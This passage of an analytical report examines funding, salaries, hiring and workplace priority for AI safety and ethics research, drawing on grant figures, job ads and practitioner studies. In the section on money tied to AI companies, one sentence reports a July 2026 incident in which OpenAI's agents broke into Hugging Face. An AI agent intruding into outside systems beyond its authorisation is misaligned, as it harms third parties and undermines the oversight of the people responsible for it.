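Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes and other ways of bringing people into the subject). This rose to $351 million in 2025 and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

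A few very large grants explain much of the increase. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. These two grants come to about $35 million and $23 million a year, so spending in 2026 will be well below the headline figure. Some of that spending will pay for data and training courses instead of safety research.

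Other philanthropies are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also supports other causes, so its planned total for 2026 may not all be for safety. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
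|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | Over $1 billion expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million directed to recipients | About $350 million, estimated from the first half of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million granted | $20–40 million planned |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million granted | $100 million planned |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million pledged | About $20 million, estimated |
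| OpenAI Foundation | Almost nothing for safety | Over $130 million announced, only part of it for safety research |

The columns add up to roughly $490 million for 2025 and $1.6 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough because they combine money at different stages of payment and may count some of it twice when one funder gives through another.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually give far more than the other funders. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community groups in December, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

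The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since sped up. Over eight months it approved $1 billion in commitments for all causes and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. The share for safety is less clear. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) listed four purposes for the first grants: defence against biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. An even split of the $130 million would give model safety about $33 million, but the foundation need not divide it evenly. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health research and AI resilience together, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that it had not said how quickly it would pay.

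### Governments and company budgets

Government grants for safety research have been small by comparison. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund with company and philanthropic partners. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone is about eight times as large as either of these programmes.

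The British government spends more than its grants alone, because the institute also employs its own researchers to test models, which costs tens of millions of pounds a year. But government safety institutes have struggled to retain staff, according to Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

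Company budgets are the biggest unknown. Frontier developers do not generally publish what they spend on safety, and people who also build products do much of the work. Outsiders can estimate spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover overheads. For 2023, assuming teams of 5 to 40 people, this gave about $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Teams have grown since, and doubling salaries probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips that large experiments need.

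Companies also pay outside researchers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety laboratory, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. This money adds to what companies spend on safety, but it also makes some outside researchers partly dependent on the firms whose models they study.

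### What ethics research receives

Ethics research has no funder comparable to Coefficient Giving. The largest recent pledge is $500 million over five years, made in October 2025 by Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of Coefficient Giving's safety commitments for 2025 and about a tenth of those it expects for 2026. Ethics researchers will receive only part of this money, because the coalition also supports campaigning and the arts, and its subjects include democracy, education, work and culture.

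Government money has come in smaller amounts. From 2019 the NSF and Amazon supported research on fairness in AI, each promising up to $10 million over three years. That is about the size of the NSF's later safety programme, so on this evidence the agency did not favour either subject. The difference in funding between fairness and safety comes from what private donors added afterwards.

Companies fund some work on everyday harms too. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on AI and children (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Whether that counts as ethics research depends on the definition. Job losses harm people, but economists who measure them would rarely call themselves ethicists, and some of the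 money will go to remedies rather than research. If all $200 million counted, it would equal two years of Humanity AI's funding.

Silva and Oduro found about as many ethics papers as safety papers at major conferences in 2025, so philanthropists are probably paying considerably more per safety paper. This doesn't measure researchers' incomes, because university salaries and general research grants support many papers in both fields. The gap matters most to people who want to leave a university and start an organisation. A safety researcher with a good plan can approach several funders who have set aside money for new organisations, while an ethics researcher has fewer funders to approach and smaller sums to ask for. People who accept the "distraction argument" that Roytburg and Miller describe will see these totals as support for it, although nobody has shown that the safety money would otherwise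 have gone to ethics.

### Where 10,000 to 1 comes from

Campaigners and researchers often contrast spending on safety with spending on capabilities, and the most striking version of the ratio is 10,000 to 1. Dividing $100 billion of commercial investment by $10 million of research money gives that ratio. The $10 million is roughly the annual value of the NSF programme. It is also close to estimates of total safety spending in 2017 (about $9 million) and matches the low end of philosopher Toby Ord's range for 2020 ($10 million to $50 million).

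The ratio cannot be right for all safety funding in 2025. If it were, Coefficient Giving's commitments alone would imply $3.5 trillion of capabilities spending in one year, more than double the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026.

A defensible ratio depends on whether data centres count as research and whether safety work inside companies is included. The table below uses assumed figures to show how much these choices matter. The first column takes $400 billion as total AI investment, roughly what the largest American technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. The second assumes that a tenth of this, $40 billion, paid for research, including the computing power to train and test new models. The table assumes that companies spend $2 billion on safety work, or 5% of the research budget. The 5% comes from Gan's model of racing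 laboratories, which devote that share of their computing power to safety. Actual companies may spend more or less. The last row subtracts the $2 billion from capabilities spending.

| What counts as safety spending | Ratio with data centres | Ratio with research only |
|---|---|---|
| One $10 million public programme | 40,000 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |
| About $490 million from philanthropies | 820 to 1 | 82 to 1 |
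| Philanthropies and company safety work | 160 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending for the same year can therefore be 40,000 to 1 or 15 to 1. Counting all data-centre spending as capabilities research inflates the ratio, because most data centres are used much of the time to answer customers' questions. Leaving that spending out entirely would also be wrong, since companies train new models in data centres. The lower ratios are flawed because they count anything a company calls safety, including work that mainly makes a product more useful.

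Spending ratios measure the amount of work, not the reward per unit of work. No one has shown that safety and capabilities should receive equal funding. Chips are expensive and thinking about failure modes is comparatively cheap, so even an ideal society would probably spend more on capabilities. Applying the social-value standard requires an estimate of what the next million dollars of safety research would achieve, and spending ratios don't provide one.

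### Nearly $3 billion

Critics of the safety movement add up the same money and find it excessive. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe, along with their donors. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier version of this tally, in which a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited this work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

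By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's total had reached nearly $3 billion. It combines money that donors have already given with money they are projected to give, so it is a poor guide to what the movement has had to spend. Coefficient Giving, for example, committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Adding the forecast for 2026, which is nearly twice that amount, would raise the total to more than $1.5 billion. The forecast may well prove correct, but money that arrives in late 2026 cannot explain what the public thought about AI in 2025.

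The tally also covers far more than research, since many of the groups Weiss-Blatt documents campaign for strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. Donations to such campaigns don't create research posts, so the total is weak evidence about whether safety researchers are well rewarded. It is better evidence about political influence, Weiss-Blatt's main interest.

Still, safety is not a poor field by academic standards, with commitments of over $1 billion a year from one funder. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now describes its own staff time, rather than money, as the main constraint, and adds that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But even $3 billion over many years is modest next to the industry. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 27 times as much, in a single share offering.

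### One funder for most of the field

Coefficient Giving supplies about 72% of the 2025 total in the table of funders. Its share is forecast to fall to around 60% in 2026, even as its own giving nearly triples, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing too. Funding credits in published research are also concentrated. In the 2026 conference tracker, 120 safety papers credited one philanthropy, and only 10 credited the next most common. Authors do not always credit their funders, so both true numbers are probably higher. Most safety papers have no visible tie to any specialist funder, so the concentration affects independent organisations more than university departments.

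Most of Coefficient Giving's own money also comes from one source, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving staff expect the foundation to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, according to their post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Other donors supplied over $200 million of what Coefficient Giving distributed across all its causes in 2025, more than double the year before. Even so, safety research could lose most of its philanthropic support if the couple changed their minds.

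Dependence on one funder makes a researcher's reward riskier, though not necessarily smaller. If that funder turns down a proposal, the remaining philanthropies may not have enough money to support it. People may also shape their plans around what they think its staff want to hear. In 2025, only three people on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team investigated grants, for a portfolio of more than $140 million, or about $47 million each. To move faster, the organisation now requires only the investigator and one other person to approve a typical grant. It approved $10 million for mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He plans an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

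Fast decisions help applicants who would otherwise wait months without pay, but they rely heavily on two people's judgement. Coefficient Giving's staff know their applicants, so they probably judge more reliably than the hurried raters in the study by Baig and colleagues. Even so, a field with several large funders would give a good idea more than one chance at funding.

Some organisations already have this protection. FAR.AI's five principal supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as Coefficient Giving, and the laboratory says the mix helps it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. Without knowing how much each supporter gives, it is hard to tell how well the laboratory would cope if the largest one left.

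### Money that depends on AI companies

Safety organisations may soon be able to apply for far more money, because owners of AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. In the interview with Smith, Berger estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The estimate builds on work by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. Both the $370 billion and the 10% rate are assumptions, and the total covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare.

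Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. Its charitable commitments consist of a fund holding 5% of the company's shares, stock pledged by employees, and a company match of up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes reported an estimate that these commitments were worth $156 billion in early trading, at about $95 a share. Two trading days later, at $87.64 a share, they were worth $144 billion. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The same promise was worth nearly $80 billion in October, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable.

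Hardly any of this money has reached a charity yet. The 5% fund has no published timetable, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. No one has said how much will go to safety. If a tenth of the $144 billion went to safety over ten years, it would provide $1.4 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

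Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. The article's example is Redwood Research, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger says that such organisations would not exist without philanthropy.

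The dependence creates two problems. One is that the money could vanish. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the $144 billion would shrink to $29 billion. Something similar has happened to safety research on a smaller scale. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave an estimated $32 million to safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading developers are to lose 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, the older funders would run short of money at the same time as the new ones.

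One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if share prices fall because the technology disappoints. But they could also fall because competition wipes out profits, or because a serious accident turns customers and regulators against a company. In those cases the models would still be in use, and outside researchers might be needed more than before.

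The other problem, which arises even when share prices rise, is that a funder whose wealth depends on a company has a reason to prefer researchers who do not damage it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this complaint about SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. Its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The essay accepts that SaferAI has issued downgrades, but argues that medical research would require disclosure of such a tie whatever the findings. The OpenAI Foundation's position is even more awkward, because it plans to pay for independent tests of AI models while most of its assets are shares in a company that makes them.

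There is no good evidence yet that these ties have softened anyone's findings. They could also bias funders who own part of one developer toward supporting harsh scrutiny of its rivals. AsiaOne reported that Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, have moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This removes the private gain, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would mostly solve both problems. Anthropic's founders cannot do that immediately because the rules of the offering prevent them from selling some of their shares for up to a year.

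## Hiring and pay for safety, ethics and capabilities work

Safety organisations with new funding need staff, and AI companies compete for many of the same people. Job advertisements show part of what each side offers. Anthropic's are the most useful because it recruits for safety, policy and capabilities work in the same city and publishes a salary range for each post.

### Salaries at Anthropic

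The clearest capabilities job is pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic recruited for this in *Research Engineer, Pre-training* in January 2026 and again in *Research Engineer, Pretraining* in May. Its alignment researchers run experiments on keeping powerful models honest and controllable, according to *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). The nearest equivalent to ethics research is studying how people use the company's models and with what effects, the subject of *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026). In policy, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) concerns what models may tell people about dangerous materials, and the company also sought an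 analyst for the Anthropic Institute, which publishes research on AI's effects on society.

| Job at Anthropic | Date in 2026 | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | January | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Pre-training engineer | January | $340,000–$425,000 |
| Societal impacts, research scientist | February | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Societal impacts, research engineer/scientist | March | $350,000–$500,000 |
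| Alignment research | March and June | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Policy manager, chemical weapons | April | $245,000–$285,000 |
| Anthropic Institute analyst | May | $295,000–$345,000 |
| Pre-training engineer | May | $350,000–$850,000 |

In January, the top of the pay range for pre-training was 25% above the top of Anthropic's alignment range. By mid-year it was 70% above, although both ranges by then started at $350,000.

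A pay range depends partly on how many levels of seniority it covers, so this apparent penalty for choosing safety may not be real. Anthropic wanted both junior and senior people for the societal impacts scientist post, and the post's range matched the one for pre-training. A few weeks later, the company advertised a different job title on the same team with a ceiling of $500,000. Published ranges also vary considerably over time. In 2024, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listed a range of $280,000 to $600,000. Anthropic is unlikely to have cut its best alignment salaries by 43% by January 2026 and then restored much of the loss by March, so at least some of these changes must come from how it writes its advertisements. The advertisements don't place jobs on a common seniority scale, so outsiders cannot compare pay for people at the same level.

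Some jobs aren't clearly safety or capabilities work. In January Anthropic offered $350,000–$500,000 to people who build reward models, more than it offered for pre-training work. Reward models score a model's answers during training, which can make the model both safer and more useful.

The pay gap between technical and policy work is clearer. The Anthropic Institute's maximum salary for an analyst with at least seven years' experience was $5,000 below the minimum for an alignment researcher. Policy salaries at other companies are also modest by this standard. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article on safety hiring, lists maximum salaries of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, $239,000 for a strategist on child and family safety policy at Google, and $209,000 for a programme manager who works on integrity and compliance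 at Meta. Google and Meta also offer bonuses and shares.

All of these jobs pay well compared with AI work in general. In August 2026, LinkedIn reported that the typical American AI job posting listed about $177,000. The bottom of the range for Anthropic's chemical weapons job is 38% above that. As with citations, safety does better than the AI average, but a skilled person at a leading company may still be able to earn more by working on capabilities.

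### Shares, and the $100 million offers

Salary may be the smaller part of what these companies pay. Anthropic tells applicants that they will also receive equity, but not how much. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026) reports that more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in October 2025, or roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them sold the maximum of $30 million, which leaves an average of about $8 million for the others. The overall average of $11 million is about 31 times the $350,000 annual difference between Anthropic's salary ceilings for alignment and pre-training.

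The sellers had built up these shares over several years, so $11 million is not annual pay. When a person joined probably mattered more than which team they joined, because early employees received shares when the company was worth far less. Equity could still hide or widen a pay gap between safety and capabilities staff. If two researchers have salaries of $500,000 and $850,000 and each also receives shares worth $1 million a year, the second earns 23% more in total instead of 70% more. If the company grants shares in proportion to salary, the gap stays at 70%. No company has published its grants by team.

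The largest reported offers went to capabilities researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million to recruit for a new superintelligence lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making such offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann agreed that they were real. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said that the figure combined several kinds of pay. Both accounts could be true if the total included shares that a recruit would earn only by staying for years. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report of an even larger package, worth $250 million over four years, for the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers.

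宁明亮Seerning argues that companies set these salaries based on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, so a researcher who makes training more efficient, or prevents one failed run, may save the company many times an ordinary salary. Safety researchers can rarely show that their work saved a similar amount.

A few very high salaries can distort an average. If ten out of 1,000 capabilities researchers earned $25 million a year and the rest earned $600,000, the average would be $844,000, and 99% of the researchers would earn less than that. The offers are therefore a poor guide to how much pay most people give up by choosing safety work, though they do show that top pay is higher in capabilities research, which might influence an ambitious student.

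### When lower pay is not a penalty

Even a carefully measured pay gap could be a compensating differential, meaning that people accept lower pay for work they prefer. Suppose that capabilities jobs pay $500,000 and that fifty equally able researchers would give up $100,000 a year to work on safety. Employers with 40 safety posts can then fill them at $400,000. The safety staff earn 20% less than they could elsewhere, but each prefers the job, and employers may value safety work just as highly as capabilities work.

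If employers want 120 safety researchers, the 50 keenest are no longer enough. Employers then have to offer $480,000 to attract the next group, and the gap shrinks to 4%. It disappears beyond 150 posts. The keenest researchers benefit most from this growth, because they now receive $80,000 more than it would take to keep them. A gap that comes from people's sense of purpose should therefore narrow as safety hiring expands. The gap in Anthropic's posted pay ranges widened in the first half of 2026, but those ranges are too erratic to be strong evidence.

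Researchers do accept less money for other things they value. Sanders and Schneier cite research which found that scientists accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for comparable jobs that don't. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for safety work.

By one count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785, while Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, even though one of Anthropic's founders had publicly refused to match Meta's pay. The count relies on what people write in their LinkedIn profiles, and 宁明亮Seerning warns that it allows only rough comparisons between companies. Anthropic's purpose may have attracted its recruits, but they may equally have expected its shares to rise, and the shares did rise.

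A compensating differential can also do some harm. A researcher who has debts or supports a family may care just as much about safety but be unable to take the pay cut, so employers who rely on enthusiasm to keep salaries down will hire from a narrower group.

### Well-paid posts that stay empty

By contrast, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities and risks, could not find enough people to hire even at salaries of up to $503,000. Business Insider reported this in August 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted a team many times larger and said that METR could raise the money for it. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

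METR had already raised its pay. In April 2025 it advertised $276,000–$420,000 for senior researchers. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* listed a range of $250,000–$450,000, with much more possible for exceptional candidates. The August maximum was 20% above the April 2025 maximum.

Well-paid jobs that go unfilled need a different remedy from jobs that pay too little. If METR offered $150,000 and had many good applicants, donors could expand safety research by funding more posts. As things are, an extra $5 million might let METR hire ten people away from other safety teams without enlarging the field. The public would gain ten evaluators who don't work for an AI company, which may be worth the money, but the other teams would have to replace them. Higher pay should also persuade more students to train for the work over several years. In the short run, courses and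 supervision for newcomers would probably add more people.

The shortage is partly due to what METR pays, though. METR's *Careers* promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", but METR has no shares to give. Someone with a $500,000 salary and shares worth another $500,000 a year would halve their income by moving to METR for its maximum salary. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that its pay comes close to that of companies only if equity is left out. Plenty of people may be able to do the job but want a million dollars a year for it.

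Newcomers can struggle to find work even during a talent shortage, because an employer that needs experienced researchers can turn away hundreds of beginners and still have posts it cannot fill.

Figures from LinkedIn suggest that demand for AI safety workers is growing well beyond a few specialist organisations. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, said in autumn 2026 that AI safety postings had risen by 91% in 12 months. American AI postings of all kinds had roughly doubled since 2023, a rise of about 26% a year. Postings grew faster still for AI forensic analysts (169%) and for experts who install AI systems at customers' sites (226%).

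The 91% increase is hard to interpret without knowing the starting number of postings, since growth from 1,000 to 1,910 would matter much less than growth from 50,000 to 95,500. InternetUA describes AI safety as covering technical researchers, risk engineers, analysts and policy specialists, and its examples include child protection and compliance. Much of the growth could therefore be in jobs that are unrelated to loss of control and that METR's ideal recruit would not apply for.

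### How many people work on safety

Few people specialise in AI safety. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research and another 500 on policy, governance and campaigning, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures come from estimating the relevant staff at more than 100 organisations from their websites and adding up the results.

The method misses anyone who studies safety at an organisation not known for it. It counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, omits many Chinese groups, and counts 10 people at a Californian research centre where a member put the figure at about 18. Most conference papers on safety have no visible link to a specialist safety organisation, which also suggests an undercount. Other errors inflate the total, since the list includes one organisation twice and counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps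 a quarter of the work concerns advanced AI. The true total is still probably well above 1,100, especially if it includes university researchers who spend only part of their time on safety.

The same problems affect the growth rate. Some of the fivefold rise in policy and governance staff since 2022 may reflect a more thorough search. The technical figures are somewhat more reliable, because the newer list also estimates staff for earlier years, and these estimates fit growth of about 21% a year. If LinkedIn's 91% accurately measures growth in demand, the supply of specialists is falling further behind.

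### Ethicists looking for work

In 2021 companies could not find enough AI ethicists. BigDATAwire's *Looking For An AI Ethicist?* (2021) compared qualified candidates to unicorns, and in it Beena Ammanath, who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's AI institute, described a rush to appoint them. By 2025 ethicists were reporting a shortage of jobs instead. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) reports that Lisa Talia Moretti, a British academic who advised businesses on using AI humanely and profitably, found in October 2024 that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff". The Hustle's *There's no time for ethics in the AI arms race*, citing the business magazine Inc., says that many others in the field described a dismal market.

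These accounts rest on what ethicists told journalists and include no count of jobs or applicants. People who have lost work are also more likely to talk about the market than people who are busy. But several specialists reported the same collapse, which is some evidence that it happened, at least for consultants and people with "ethics" in their job titles.

Larger datasets point to rising demand for ethics skills. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, examined 4.46 million American AI job postings from 2018 to 2023. The share that listed ethics or governance skills rose from about 6% in 2018 to about 10% in 2023. The total number of AI postings was nearly the same in both years, so the number listing these skills must have risen by roughly two thirds.

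Most of those postings were not for ethicists. Wiese and colleagues searched for skills such as fairness, privacy law and risk management, which employers also want in other jobs. In 2023, for example, ethics skills appeared in nearly 5% of all postings for computer and information research scientists and in just over 2% of those for financial specialists. Some of the people hired would spend little of their time on ethics. The OECD and the labour-market firm Lightcast searched for narrower terms, such as "AI ethics" and "responsible AI", and found them in under 2% of AI postings on average across 14 countries, according to Wall Street Examiner's *Are Ethics Taking a Backseat in AI Jobs?*. The gap between 2% and 10% comes largely from the choice of search terms, though the two searches also covered different countries.

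The two kinds of evidence are consistent if companies have made ethics part of other people's jobs. The Hustle reports that machine-learning engineers have similarly taken over most of the work of prompt engineers, who specialize in writing instructions for AI models. Engineers who know some privacy law may be in more demand than before even as ethicists who cannot program have fewer jobs to apply for. But the job postings data end in 2023, before the slump that Moretti noticed, so demand for ethics skills may also have fallen since.

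Anthropic's job posting for societal impacts research fits this explanation. Candidates need experience with machine-learning systems, while experience researching societal impacts is "a plus but not required". The top salary of $850,000 shows that a company will pay as much for this kind of research as for pre-training, but that doesn't help a sociologist who has studied discrimination for ten years and never trained a model.

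Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* reports, citing an article in The Economist, that AI companies have also begun to hire philosophers. It also gives US unemployment rates of 7% for computer science graduates and 5.1% for philosophy graduates. Those rates cover graduates in every kind of job, so they are weak evidence about the market for ethicists. The hiring itself is better evidence, but a handful of companies could recruit eagerly and still employ very few philosophers.

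### From universities to companies

Company pay also draws researchers out of universities, where most research on ethics and bias takes place. Sanders and Schneier report an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

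The ratio compares people who differ in both age and reputation, so it overstates the effect of either one alone. It also doesn't show how many people leave. If the average veteran had a 0.01% chance of moving in a given year, the young star's chance would be 1%, and a university could easily replace those who left. If the veteran's chance were 0.1%, the star's would be 10%, and about four in ten young stars would leave within five years. The estimate covers AI researchers in general, so safety and ethics researchers may leave at quite different rates.

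Sanders and Schneier worry about the loss of independent criticism and ethical scrutiny. The effect on safety research is mixed. Researchers who join a frontier developer gain computing power, access to unreleased models and, judging by citations, a much larger audience. But they may find it harder to publish evidence that their employer's product hurts people, a subject on which companies publish little. Ethics research has more to lose from such moves, because much of it finds fault with products already on sale and companies offer fewer jobs doing it.

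Departures may also worsen the shortage of safety researchers that METR complains about. A professor who supervises five doctoral students at a time might train 15 or 20 researchers over a career. If a company hires that professor at 32, it gains an experienced researcher, but the field loses the people the professor would have trained unless the company trains as many itself.

Independent work can survive outside universities. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR because she thought the field needed an organisation that could judge AI companies freely. METR takes no money from frontier developers or their employees, but it accepts computing power from the developers and depends on their cooperation to test models before release. Philanthropic funding lets it pay salaries that few universities could match. Even so, its 35 staff assess models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta,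 and each of those companies can try to recruit them with offers of shares.

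## How companies treat safety and ethics work once people are hired

Well-paid employees can still lack the time, staff or authority to do their jobs well. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build or oversee AI products in companies. More than 120 of those studies mention that employers give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

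### What the studies of practitioners found

Many studies describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, particularly in design, user research and policy. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, which leaves few people able to run fairness tests. Even managers who work on responsible AI often spend their hiring budgets on product work. The people left to do the responsible-AI work take on tasks well beyond their official roles, which several studies link to burnout.

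Product teams usually set the deadlines and budgets, so a fairness or privacy check has to fit into whatever time is left before launch. Practitioners said this often limited them to superficial tests, and that senior managers resisted checks that would cost money or delay a release. In some studies, practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. This is the most direct evidence in the review that the low priority of responsible-AI work affects careers as well as products.

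Start-ups have even less room for safety and ethics work than large companies, which at least tend to have dedicated teams. Start-up staff often see the value of testing for bias, but a company that may run out of money within a year has little time for it.

Deng and colleagues also found progress. In studies from before 2022, fairness testing usually depended on a few advocates or began after a public scandal. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established procedures, specialist jobs and regular use of testing tools. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people now took AI ethics more seriously. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

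The complaint about priorities has continued despite this progress. Of the 161 studies, 107 were published in 2023 or later. At least 67 of these include the complaint, since at most 40 of the 161 leave it out, though some of their interviews will have taken place a year or more before publication.

The evidence is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal how a deadline cut a test short, but not whether a company neglects ethics more than other work, such as maintaining old code, where engineers might complain just as much. More than 120 studies also report that practitioners lack the necessary training, so some poor work has causes other than a shortage of time or money. The reviewers are close to their subject, since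 all nine have published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft.

### Performance reviews and promotion

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, when few companies had formal roles for responsible AI work. Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers on top of their jobs. Employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and performance reviews didn't account for tasks such as investigating bias. Some tried to express the value of their responsible AI work in clicks, new users or lost customers, but these measures suited it poorly.

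In the earlier two-task model of speed and safety, leaving a task out of the review sets its pay rate at zero. With γ at 0.5 and speed paying 1 a unit, a worker puts effort into safety only if it is worth more than 0.5 a unit to them, and without pay, all of that value has to come from personal concern. The volunteers evidently cared enough, and some risked their own advancement. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

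Rakova and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and looked for people already active in the field, so the share of volunteers may not be typical even of 2019. A few of the organisations recognised and paid for the work. But the pressure Rakova and colleagues describe has lasted. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners and found that employers still put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection.

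Product managers decide what a team builds and get it ready for customers. For a newer study, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. One interviewee complained of being unable to get promoted without releasing a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Others described a similar conflict between delivery targets and preventing harm.

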